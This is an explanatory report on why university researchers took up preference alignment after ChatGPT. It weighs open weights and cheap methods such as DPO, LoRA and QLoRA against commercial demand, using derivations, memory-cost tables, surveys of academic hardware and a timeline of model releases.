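# Why academics took up preference alignment after ChatGPT: open weights and cheap methods versus commercial demand

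## What needs explaining, and what do the two explanations claim?

Preference alignment trains a language model on comparisons between its answers, so that it gives more of the kind people prefer. It is a large part of turning a program that only continues text into an assistant such as ChatGPT. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is older than these assistants. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a version for following instructions in its 2022 InstructGPT paper.

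Few people outside the companies had hands-on experience with preference alignment at that point. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a tutorial on it in 2023 and later recalled, in Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025*, that it had felt like a review of the InstructGPT paper. University researchers then began to publish on preference alignment in large numbers, and this rapid growth from 2023 is the academic surge. When Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed a new training formula in *SimPO* in May 2024, they compared it with eight rival formulas from universities and companies, the oldest of which had been around for little more than a year. They found that many of the rivals did no better than the standard formula.

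The supply-side explanation is that academics took up preference alignment because open weights and cheap methods made it feasible for them. The competing commercial-demand explanation is that they took it up because companies needed the technique and rewarded work on it.

### One group's change of subject

Mengzhou Xia was a doctoral student at Princeton University, where she worked with Danqi Chen on making language models smaller and cheaper. In 2022 she published a method of pruning, or cutting parts out of a trained model so that it runs faster. That year, university groups had few capable models on which to run RLHF. In March 2023, Stanford CRFM researchers still complained in *Alpaca* (2023), their announcement of a chat model they had built, that no easily accessible model came close to the closed commercial ones.

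By 2024 Xia and Chen were writing about preference alignment. They developed the SimPO method with Yu Meng of the University of Virginia and tested it on two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They did all the training on eight H100 GPUs, graphics processors that large companies buy by the thousand. In her lecture *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*, Xia said that training a third model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, took under two hours. The resulting model ranked first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing models.

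This case fits either explanation. In the lecture, Xia described her research as "within an academic budget" and also as something that could "influence industry practices". The models came from companies. A US National Science Foundation grant paid for part of the work, but Xia also held an Apple fellowship, and her page lists internships at Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg. She and Chen may not have wanted to run RLHF in 2022, in which case cheaper methods did not free them to pursue an existing interest. One group is not enough to decide between the explanations, and the rest of the argument uses terms that need defining.

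### What the work involves

A language model starts as a base model, a network that a developer has trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word fragment, and that nobody has yet tuned to follow instructions or preferences. This training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, and is the expensive part. Xia estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, took 1.5 million GPU hours and cost more than three million dollars. The same training would occupy Princeton's cluster for about four months.

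A model has open weights if its developer lets others download, run and modify those numbers. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and outsiders send it text through an interface. Companies often restrict access to the probabilities that a closed model assigns to each word fragment, according to *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024). Preference training works by changing those probabilities, so a researcher needs the weights to invent a new method.

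Preference alignment uses preference data, which consists of prompts, each with two answers and a mark for the one that a person (or, in some datasets, another language model) preferred. RLHF uses this data indirectly. The developer first trains the language model on good example answers, then trains a separate network, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones a person would prefer. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, called the procedure complex and often unstable.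 It requires several networks and generates new text throughout the reinforcement learning.

An offline method learns from a fixed set of comparisons and samples no new answers during training. Most later papers build on one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2023. For any given scoring rule, a formula describes the model that RLHF should produce. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to score an answer by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the starting model. This removes the need to build a reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

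SimPO also drops the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO needs for comparison. It scores an answer only by the average log-probability of its word fragments, which makes training somewhat faster and less memory-intensive. For some experiments, though, Meng and colleagues still used a reward model. They had the language model write five answers to each prompt and used an existing reward model to pick the best one.

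LoRA and QLoRA reduce computing needs in a different way. With LoRA, a researcher freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in four bits each to save memory. Both work with PPO as well as DPO. In this report, "academic hardware" means the one to eight GPUs that a university researcher can typically use for one experiment, for days or sometimes weeks.

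### The supply-side account

One explanation is that academics were interested in preference alignment all along but could not do the experiments. If so, removing the obstacles was enough to produce the surge in papers, with no change in their motives. People who were there describe it in roughly this way. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023). Meta had just opened LLaMA's weights to researchers, and the race he meant was to train the model on example answers, the step before preference training. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024), a guest lecture at Stanford, includes a slide with the line "Much easier to get into alignment research".

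The account bundles together three claims, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

With open weights, a university doesn't have to pay for pretraining. Open weights alone could have been enough for a well-equipped lab to take up preference alignment, since PPO also runs on downloaded models. StableVicuna, which Lambert calls the first open RLHF model, was trained with PPO on public datasets.

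Cheap fine-tuning (LoRA and QLoRA) is useful only to labs that already have model weights. It may explain how many labs could join the surge, and how little money they needed, without explaining why the surge began. If most papers came from groups with eight good GPUs, cheap fine-tuning may have mattered little.

Doing without a reward model removes a network, a training stage and much trial and error. This did not depend on LLaMA, since Rafailov and colleagues ran their experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, smaller than the smallest LLaMA. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most supposedly aligned open models had been trained only on example answers. On that evidence, open weights alone had not opened the field, at least not in the first three months after LLaMA's release.

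Even together, the three leave out the cost of preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the technique, describes budgets of $100,000 to $1 million as beyond the reach of open groups. Academics avoided this cost by using published datasets or by replacing human judges with language models. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for cheap experiments of this kind, used paid access to commercial models for the judging, so part of the supply came directly from the closed companies' products.

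### The commercial-demand account

By 2023 companies were selling, or about to sell, products that depended on RLHF. Lambert's lecture lists ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as models in which it was a key factor. Such companies want steadier, cheaper training, and they can give academics reasons to want the same through fellowships, internships, jobs and gifts of computing time. They can also adopt a published method, which brings its inventors citations and standing. Adoption can be quick. Shortly after the conference that published DPO, Andrew Ng wrote in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter in his AI newsletter, that Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, already used the method.

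If the demand explanation is right, low-cost methods had little to do with why academics took up preference alignment. They would have worked on it even with weaker models or on a company's computers, and would have developed methods that needed fewer resources along the way, because the subject mattered enough to them. DPO could be one of those methods.

ChatGPT complicates the commercial explanation because it created a market and also made it hard to doubt that learning from comparisons did much for large models. Lambert does caution that RLHF seems "necessary, but not sufficient" for such a product. Still, this evidence would interest even researchers who did not care whether chat assistants made money, and some of it came before ChatGPT. Ng credits the InstructGPT paper, published months earlier, with making RLHF a key algorithm.

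ChatGPT also brought public attention, which influences students, journalists, conference reviewers and grant agencies whether or not the assistants turn a profit. When Stanford CRFM presented Alpaca, it argued that academics should engage because many people now used such models, even for work, and the models produced false information, stereotypes and toxic language. This argument rests on public consequences and would apply even if no company wanted the research. Evidence that ChatGPT set off the surge therefore supports the commercial-demand account less than it seems to, because that account requires the market to have caused the surge.

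### Technology push and demand pull

Economists have debated a similar question about inventions in general since the 1960s. "Technology push" is the view that new technical possibilities drive innovation and uses follow. "Demand pull" is the view that buyers' wants drive innovation and research has "a merely reactive role", as the innovation scholar Roy Rothwell put it (quoted in the Open University's *Market (demand) pull*). Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand, arguing that inventive effort goes where the market for its results is growing.

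By the late 1970s, several studies of firms had concluded that demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed these studies critically in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They concluded, as quoted in Open University's *Third-generation innovation*, that pure push and pure pull are extreme and atypical cases of a more general interaction between technological capabilities and market needs. A few years later, Giovanni Dosi thought that demand-pull theories in particular had a crude picture of how technical change happens. Chidamber and Kon (1994) examined eight key studies in *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success* and called the research inconclusive. Most economists now hold that both forces matter.

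The two causes can be complements, meaning that each has more effect when the other is present. Academics won't write papers about tuning open weights if they have no reason to tune them, or about a pressing commercial problem that only a company can afford to work on. If the causes combined this way, it makes little sense to ask what share of the surge each produced, but we can still ask what would have happened without the open weights or without the commercial demand.

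The terms "push" and "pull" fit academics imperfectly because they come from theories about firms, which sell what they invent. Professors don't sell their research, so demand has to reach them through money, careers or prestige, and those channels should leave traces. *Demand-pull and technology-push* (Hötte, 2022) took a similar approach to 307 American manufacturing industries, using trade between industries as the trace of demand and patent citations as the trace of technology. Proof that RLHF works is hard to classify because it came from a company with a product but gave academics technical knowledge, which belongs with push.

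### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations about things that anyone can check.

| | If supply drove the surge | If commercial demand drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of papers | Growth starts after capable open weights and offline methods appear, and steps up with new releases | Growth starts after ChatGPT and follows the market, whatever weights are available |
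| Models and hardware | Open models small enough for one to eight GPUs | Whatever the companies care about, including closed models and borrowed company machines |
| Authors | Many groups with no company ties, including newcomers to the subject | Company co-authors, and academics with company funding or internships |
| Methods | Those that fit academic hardware, even where companies prefer others | Those that companies use, and the problems that companies have with them |
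| Stated reasons | Cost, complexity, access, reproducibility | The needs of products and their users |

Timing does little to separate the two explanations, because ChatGPT and LLaMA arrived only about three months apart and a paper takes months to write. Faster growth from the middle of 2023 would fit both. Comparing preference alignment with neighbouring subjects helps more. If attention drove the growth, research that needs no weights, such as writing better prompts for ChatGPT, should have grown at the same time and about as fast. If the two causes reinforced each other, open weights released after ChatGPT should have led to more preference-alignment work than equally usable weights released before it.

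The methods test can help distinguish the two explanations because academic and commercial practice differed. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that ChatGPT and Claude rely on methods with a reward model, while methods without one often had the best results on academic benchmarks. An academic working to a company's needs would presumably have spent more time on PPO, which uses a reward model. But companies also like cheaper methods, so a paper on DPO is only weak evidence for the supply explanation. A paper on the details of PPO, from a university that struggled to run it, would be stronger evidence for the demand explanation.

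Authorship has a similar problem. A company fellowship may have drawn a student to the subject, or the company may have picked a student already working on it, and the two cases can be distinguished only by their dates. Stated reasons are probably the weakest of the five kinds of evidence. Researchers open papers with what reviewers expect, which after 2022 often meant a sentence about ChatGPT. Few would write in an introduction that they chose a topic because it might get them hired.

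## What did preference training cost a university lab before and after the cheap methods?

If a determined university lab could already run RLHF in 2022, the supply-side account is weak, because few academics would have been waiting for easier methods. RLHF demanded graphics memory, machine time and patience, and the newer methods reduced these demands by very different amounts.

### RLHF with PPO, step by step

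The lab first trains a base model on example answers and keeps two copies of the result. It continues training one copy, called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model that generates the text. The other copy, called the reference, stays frozen as a record of how the model behaved before preference training.

Next comes the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual way to build one: copy the model that learned from example answers, and add a final layer that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word fragment. The lab trains this copy on the comparison data. It relies on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer:

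$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the score. People are equally likely to pick either answer when the scores are equal, and they pick the first about 73 percent of the time when its score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

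The reinforcement learning then runs in a loop:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores it.
2. The reference computes how probable it would have found the same answers. The lab subtracts a penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's probabilities pull away from the reference's.
3. The value model, a fourth network, predicts the score that the policy can expect on this prompt.
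4. PPO makes answers that beat the prediction more probable and the others less probable, in small steps (hence "proximal"). It also corrects the value model. The loop starts again with fresh answers, because the policy has changed.

This loop trains the policy and the value model but keeps the reference and the reward model frozen. Training a network takes several times as much memory as keeping one frozen, because the lab must also store a correction for every parameter and a running record of past corrections.

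The value model is the least obvious of the four. Rafailov and colleagues trace the need for it to a term in the training objective that depends only on the prompt. For some prompts, almost any answer gets a high score. Ignoring this doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make the updates so noisy that training becomes unstable. A learned value model corrects for this, though it can also be hard to train. Some earlier groups instead subtracted the score of one human-written answer.

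Labs can save memory by attaching the value model to the policy as a small extra output, called a "value head". In late 2023, Interconnects' *RLHF progress* reported that TRL, an open software library for this kind of training, worked this way, while many successful company recipes used a separate network, which meant keeping another model copy in memory.

A language model is slow to write new answers because each word fragment depends on the ones before it. An answer of 300 fragments takes 300 passes through the network, one after another, whereas a model training on an existing text processes all the fragments at once. With PPO, the lab has to generate new answers for every batch.

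PPO also needed tuning. For a test in which models learned to write positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues started from an off-the-shelf PPO implementation and had to normalise the rewards and search further for good settings to improve its results. For a dialogue test, they used a PPO model published by someone else, but found no prompt or sampling setting with which it beat a 2.8-billion-parameter base model that had no preference training. They were proposing a rival method and had little incentive to get the best results from PPO, but the dialogue result still suggests how hard RLHF was to get right outside the companies.

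### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF looks for a policy π that earns high scores without drifting far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and here equals the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from π_ref.

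PPO approaches the best policy by trial and error, but a formula for it exists. Lambert goes through the proof in his lecture. Put both terms inside one average, divide by β and flip the sign, and the problem becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log w(y\mid x)\big], \qquad w(y\mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here w is the reference's probability, reweighted by the score. The expression would itself be a KL divergence if w were a probability distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide. But w falls short in one respect: summed over all answers, it doesn't come to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the division has no effect on which π is best, and the best policy must equal the repaired w:

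$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{w(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the reference's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the score, and rescale so that the total is one. Nobody can use this directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the score instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

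The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z(x) term, which nobody can compute, so it cancels.

An invented example shows how Z(x) cancels. Suppose the reference gives two answers an even chance, β is 1, and the scores are 1 and 0. The formula moves the first answer to 73 percent and the second to 27 percent. Someone who knows only these probabilities can recover the gap between the scores, because the logarithm of 0.73/0.5 is about 0.38, the logarithm of 0.27/0.5 is about −0.62, and the two differ by 1. Calculating the scores themselves would require Z(x), but the gap is enough to predict which answer people prefer.

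The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the ideal policy and asks it to make the recorded choices probable. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

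Here s_θ is the score implied by the model's probabilities, without the Z(x) term. The result is an ordinary loss function for ranking the two answers in each pair, and a lab can minimise it with the software it already uses to train on example answers. According to Interconnects, the change is four to six lines of code. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation and names simpler implementation and steadier training as the practical gains.

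The lab no longer needs a value model or a reward model. It still needs a reference model and a starting model already trained on example answers. Where no such starting model existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by training on the preferred answers alone.

DPO still needs comparison data. The first university paper on DPO got its data largely from companies, using about 170,000 conversations published by Anthropic for dialogue and human judgements collected by OpenAI researchers for summaries. Later groups turned to datasets in which GPT-4 had chosen the better response. Interconnects estimated that a comparison dataset broad enough to train a general reward model costs on the order of millions of dollars.

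The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but in practice they can produce different models. PPO learns from answers the policy has just written, whereas DPO learns only from the pairs in the dataset, which Lambert thinks makes its best possible performance slightly lower. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, so a model can reduce it by making both less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

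The 2023 evidence suggests that DPO lost little quality compared with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the same six-billion-parameter model with each method to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's, and human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58 percent of cases. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the rates against human-written summaries were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues were testing their own method on small models, so the results are weak evidence that DPO is better than PPO. The results are better evidence that a small group could get a competitive result with little tuning, since the researchers did not meaningfully tune β for the summaries.

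DPO still needed the right learning rate, and until autumn 2023 most groups set it too high to get strong results. Interconnects gives the rate that worked as 5×10⁻⁷, which is 600 times smaller than the usual machine learning default of 3×10⁻⁴. The Allen Institute for AI copied the settings of Zephyr, another group's seven-billion-parameter model, to train its own 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, and the first attempt succeeded. Settings that other people can copy are especially useful to a lab with few GPUs, because it doesn't have the compute for many failed runs.

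### LoRA and QLoRA

LoRA attacks the memory that learning takes up. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked at Microsoft and wanted to adapt one very large model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. They started from the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task changes its weight matrices in a simple way, which a much smaller set of numbers can describe. They keep each original matrix W₀ frozen and add a correction:

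$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The lab chooses the rank r, which is small, and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so at the first step the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

LoRA trains r × (d + k) parameters for each d × k matrix, where full training would adjust all d × k. In a model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers, applying LoRA with r = 16 to two 4096 × 4096 matrices per layer means training 16 × 8192 = 131,072 parameters per matrix instead of 16.8 million. Across all 64 matrices, that makes about 8.4 million, or 0.12 percent of the model. LoRA also reduces the optimiser's memory use. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, standard training keeps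 running averages of the gradient and its square, and with LoRA it keeps them only for the added matrices, called the adapter.

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on models of several sizes. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a model with 125 million parameters averaged 86.4 when all its parameters were trained and 87.2 with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and raised training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 word fragments per second on each GPU.

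Microsoft published LoRA in June 2021, almost two years before DPO, but there was no wave of university papers on preference alignment in between, so LoRA alone can't have caused the academic surge.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO. The method stores each frozen weight in four bits instead of the usual 16, so a weight can take only sixteen values. It spaces these values to suit a bell curve, which a network's weights roughly follow, and compresses the scaling constants that go with them. The adapter keeps its higher precision, and training passes corrections back to it through the compressed weights. QLoRA also uses paged optimisers to handle short spikes in memory use.

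With this method, a model of 65 billion parameters fits on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would take 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 33 at four. Dettmers reports that his best chat model, Guanaco, reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's level on the Vicuna chatbot test after 24 hours of fine-tuning on one GPU. He trained his models on example answers and instructions. The method isn't limited to that kind of data, but the hardware claims are for fine-tuning in general, not for DPO or PPO specifically.

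With LoRA, DPO's reference model needs an extra pass but no extra memory. The reference is the model as it was before preference training, and it stays in memory because LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged. To get the reference's probabilities, the lab switches the adapter off and runs the pair of answers through the frozen weights. It then switches the adapter on and runs them again. This works only if the frozen weights already include what the model learned from example answers. If the lab used LoRA for that stage too, it first adds the finished correction into W₀ and starts a new adapter.

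### Seven billion parameters, in gigabytes

The figures in the table below are calculated from the following assumptions, not measured on a machine. All networks have seven billion parameters. A trained parameter takes 16 bytes: four for its value, four for its gradient (the correction that training computes), and eight for the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps. These are 32-bit values, which Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes as common practice in training. A frozen parameter takes two bytes, or half a byte under QLoRA. The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while training on a batch. The LoRA rows use the adapter of 8.4 million parameters described above.

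| Method | Networks that learn | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate value model | policy 112 GB, value model 112 GB | reference 14 GB, reward model 14 GB | 252 GB |
| PPO, value head on the policy | policy 112 GB | reference 14 GB, reward model 14 GB | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy 112 GB | reference 14 GB | 126 GB |
| PPO with LoRA | two adapters, 0.3 GB | policy base (also the reference) 14 GB, value base 14 GB, reward model 14 GB | 42 GB |
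| DPO with LoRA | one adapter, 0.1 GB | base (also the reference) 14 GB | 14 GB |
| DPO with QLoRA | one adapter, 0.1 GB | base in four bits 3.5 GB | 4 GB |

Switching from PPO to DPO alone halves the memory a lab needs, while keeping PPO and adding LoRA cuts it by five-sixths, from 252 to 42 gigabytes. LoRA therefore accounts for most of the reduction. Once a lab uses LoRA, switching from PPO to DPO saves another 28 gigabytes, about the capacity of one consumer graphics card. But if the lab also trains its reward model as an adapter, all four PPO networks can share one frozen base, and PPO needs little more than 14 gigabytes, about the same as DPO.

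The second row further weakens the case that DPO saves memory. With TRL's value head, PPO needed only 14 gigabytes more than DPO, the size of one frozen reward model. University groups that ran PPO with open software in 2023 would have been closer to the second row than the first. DPO mainly saved them from repeatedly generating answers, training a reward model in a separate stage, and doing the many runs it took to get PPO to work.

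The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is probably high. Hu and colleagues' 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3 works out to about seven. At that rate, PPO would take about 124 gigabytes and DPO about 62, while the LoRA rows would hardly change. LoRA's savings would be proportionally smaller, but still the largest in the table.

Lambert suggests another way to save memory. The reference model never changes, so a lab can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, save them and unload the model. He says this cuts peak memory by about half, but on the table's assumptions it would cut full DPO's peak only from 126 to 112 gigabytes. His figure makes sense where the policy and the reference model take up roughly equal space, as they would if a lab used LoRA but kept a separate copy of the reference model.

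Activations add substantially to the memory needed in the last two rows of the table. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of fine-tuning for financial text, reports measured memory use for Llama 3 8B with a small adapter. With 16-bit weights, the model took up 16 gigabytes and training took 31. With 4-bit weights, the model took up four gigabytes and training took just over eight. It is therefore reasonable to double the figures in those two rows, and DPO may need more because every example contains two answers. A lab with a single 24-gigabyte card could not count on running DPO on such a model with plain LoRA, but it had room to spare with QLoRA.

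### What university labs had

How much these numbers mattered depends on the hardware universities had. The most detailed evidence comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a Brown University study that surveyed academic AI researchers for three weeks in April 2024. Fifty people from 35 institutions answered, most of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, and buying was cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

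The respondents' most common cards were the RTX 3090 (a desktop card with 24 GB of memory), the A6000 (a workstation card with 48 GB) and the A100 (a data-centre card with 80 GB). Comparing four of each with the memory table gives a rough idea of what a lab could fit in memory. The prices are based on Khandelwal and colleagues' quotes from September 2024 and include the server.

| Four cards | Total memory | Price in dollars | What fits, before activations |
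|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 96 GB | about 13,000 | PPO or DPO with LoRA |
| A6000 | 192 GB | about 27,000 | also full DPO, and full PPO with a value head |
| A100 | 320 GB | about 85,000 | also full PPO with a separate value model |

A lab with four A100s could hold PPO in memory at seven billion parameters, even on the pessimistic count of 16 bytes per trained parameter. Such data-centre cards were fairly common, with 50% more respondents reporting access to them than to desktop or workstation cards. Meng, Xia and Chen trained SimPO on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes between them, more than twice what PPO needs. Memory prevented labs with desktop cards and small workstations from running PPO at this size. For other labs it was only an inconvenience, so they must have had other reasons for not using PPO.

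The survey responses suggest some of those reasons. One respondent reported waiting two to three days for GPUs, and another reported much longer waits before conference deadlines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. A method that needs many runs before it works is much harder to use on such a cluster than its memory use suggests, because each failed run sends a student back to the end of the queue. On this reading, DPO's stability mattered more to universities than its lower memory use. The survey had no questions about PPO, though, so this is an inference from the working conditions respondents described.

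The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it probably over-represents people who train large models. It also describes the spring of 2024, a year into the surge, when some labs may already have bought better GPUs to work on language models, so the machines of 2022 were probably worse. The averages also hide large differences. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

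Gil and Jha's (2024) *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* gives a similar picture from a meeting of researchers that the US National Science Foundation funded that May. Participants said that academics often fine-tuned smaller models on individual computers. They agreed that the available hardware was shaping researchers' choice of topics, and that students need reliable access to a cluster to graduate on time. This first-hand testimony is close to the supply-side account, but the workshop met to plan public investment in computing, so its participants had an interest in stressing how much the lack of it held them back. They also described a workaround that fits the commercial-demand account better, in which students on internships and professors with company posts could use clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, although they could not always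 publish the results.

LoRA, QLoRA and DPO don't reduce the compute needed for pretraining, which a lab can avoid only by starting from open weights. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take academics to reproduce Pythia, an openly documented family of language models, using every speed-up they could find. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days on four A100s or nearly five years on four RTX 3090s. Even the 2.8-billion-parameter version, which Rafailov and colleagues used in their dialogue test, would take 71 days on four A100s.

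### How well LoRA stands in for full training

The small numbers in the memory table would overstate LoRA's benefit to universities if it produced clearly worse models. Hu and colleagues found no loss on their tasks, but they tested mostly older and smaller models. The question stayed open for years, and recent studies partly disagree.

The most systematic test comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which in 2025 trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and with full training, searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank did as well as full training and learned just as fast. It did worse than full training when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and also with large batches, whatever the rank. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide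 for TRL users, summarises the result as equal performance with about 67 percent of the computation, if the user configures LoRA correctly.

The finding was stronger for reinforcement learning. LoRA matched full training even at rank 1 on mathematics problems where the reward was for a correct answer. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little a model can learn from each attempt, since a score carries perhaps one bit of information. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield some 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters. If the same holds for scores from a reward model, PPO with LoRA works about as well as full PPO, and the memory table indicates that any lab with two or three good cards could have run it. The argument is harder to apply to DPO, because the model learns from the full text of both answers even though each comparison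 records a single choice. Thinking Machines Lab did not test DPO.

Other work is less favourable to LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two procedures produce weight matrices with very different structures, so models that score the same on a test may differ internally. This hardly matters to a group that wants to know which loss function gives better answers, but it might matter a great deal to one that studies what preference training does to a model. Tastan's *LoFT*, a 2026 conference paper, changes how the optimiser treats the adapter so that it imitates full training more closely. Tastan reports that this consistently beats standard LoRA and substantially narrows the performance gap with full training. Thinking Machines Lab may have reached a different result because it searched for the best learning rate in every setting and adapted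 all the weight matrices.

The example of 8.4 million parameters follows Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates word fragments to one another. Thinking Machines Lab found this clearly weaker than adapting the other large matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. Scaled down from the company's parameter counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a rank 16 adapter on all matrices has about 44 million parameters and adds only about 0.7 gigabytes to the figures in the table. Many papers after 2021 followed Hu and colleagues' recommendation, so some early university results with LoRA probably fell short of what the same cards could have produced.

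## Do the dates of the papers fit the LLaMA and Mistral releases?

By mid-2023 a university lab with a few good GPUs could run preference training. If that is why academics took it up, their papers should follow the releases that brought the cost down, with enough delay to do the work. They do come after those releases, but the delays are long.

### The releases in order

| Date | Event | Relevance to preference alignment |
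|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | A language model that outsiders can retrain, though a weak one |
| June 2021 | Microsoft publishes LoRA; EleutherAI releases GPT-J (6 billion) | Cheap fine-tuning and a larger open model in the same month |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper | A public description of RLHF for following instructions |
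| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes its dialogue comparisons | Free preference data |
| May 2022 | Meta releases OPT (up to 175 billion, the largest only on request) | Open models in many sizes |
| May to October 2022 | Quark, ILQL and RL4LMs | Academic reinforcement learning on language models |
| October 2022 | Google releases Flan-T5 (up to 11 billion) | An open model that already follows instructions |
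| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | A market, and proof that the technique works at scale |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) to researchers | A capable model small enough for academic hardware |
| 3 March 2023 | LLaMA's weights leak | Anyone can download them |
| 13 March 2023 | Stanford presents Alpaca | LLaMA trained on example answers |
| April 2023 | StableVicuna | RLHF with PPO on open weights |
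| May 2023 | QLoRA and DPO | Less memory; no reward model |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 (up to 70 billion) | A licence that allows most commercial use |
| September 2023 | Mistral AI releases Mistral 7B | A stronger small model |
| October 2023 | UltraFeedback and Zephyr | New preference data, and a DPO recipe that works |
| November 2023 | Allen Institute for AI releases Tülu 2 | The same recipe at 70 billion parameters |

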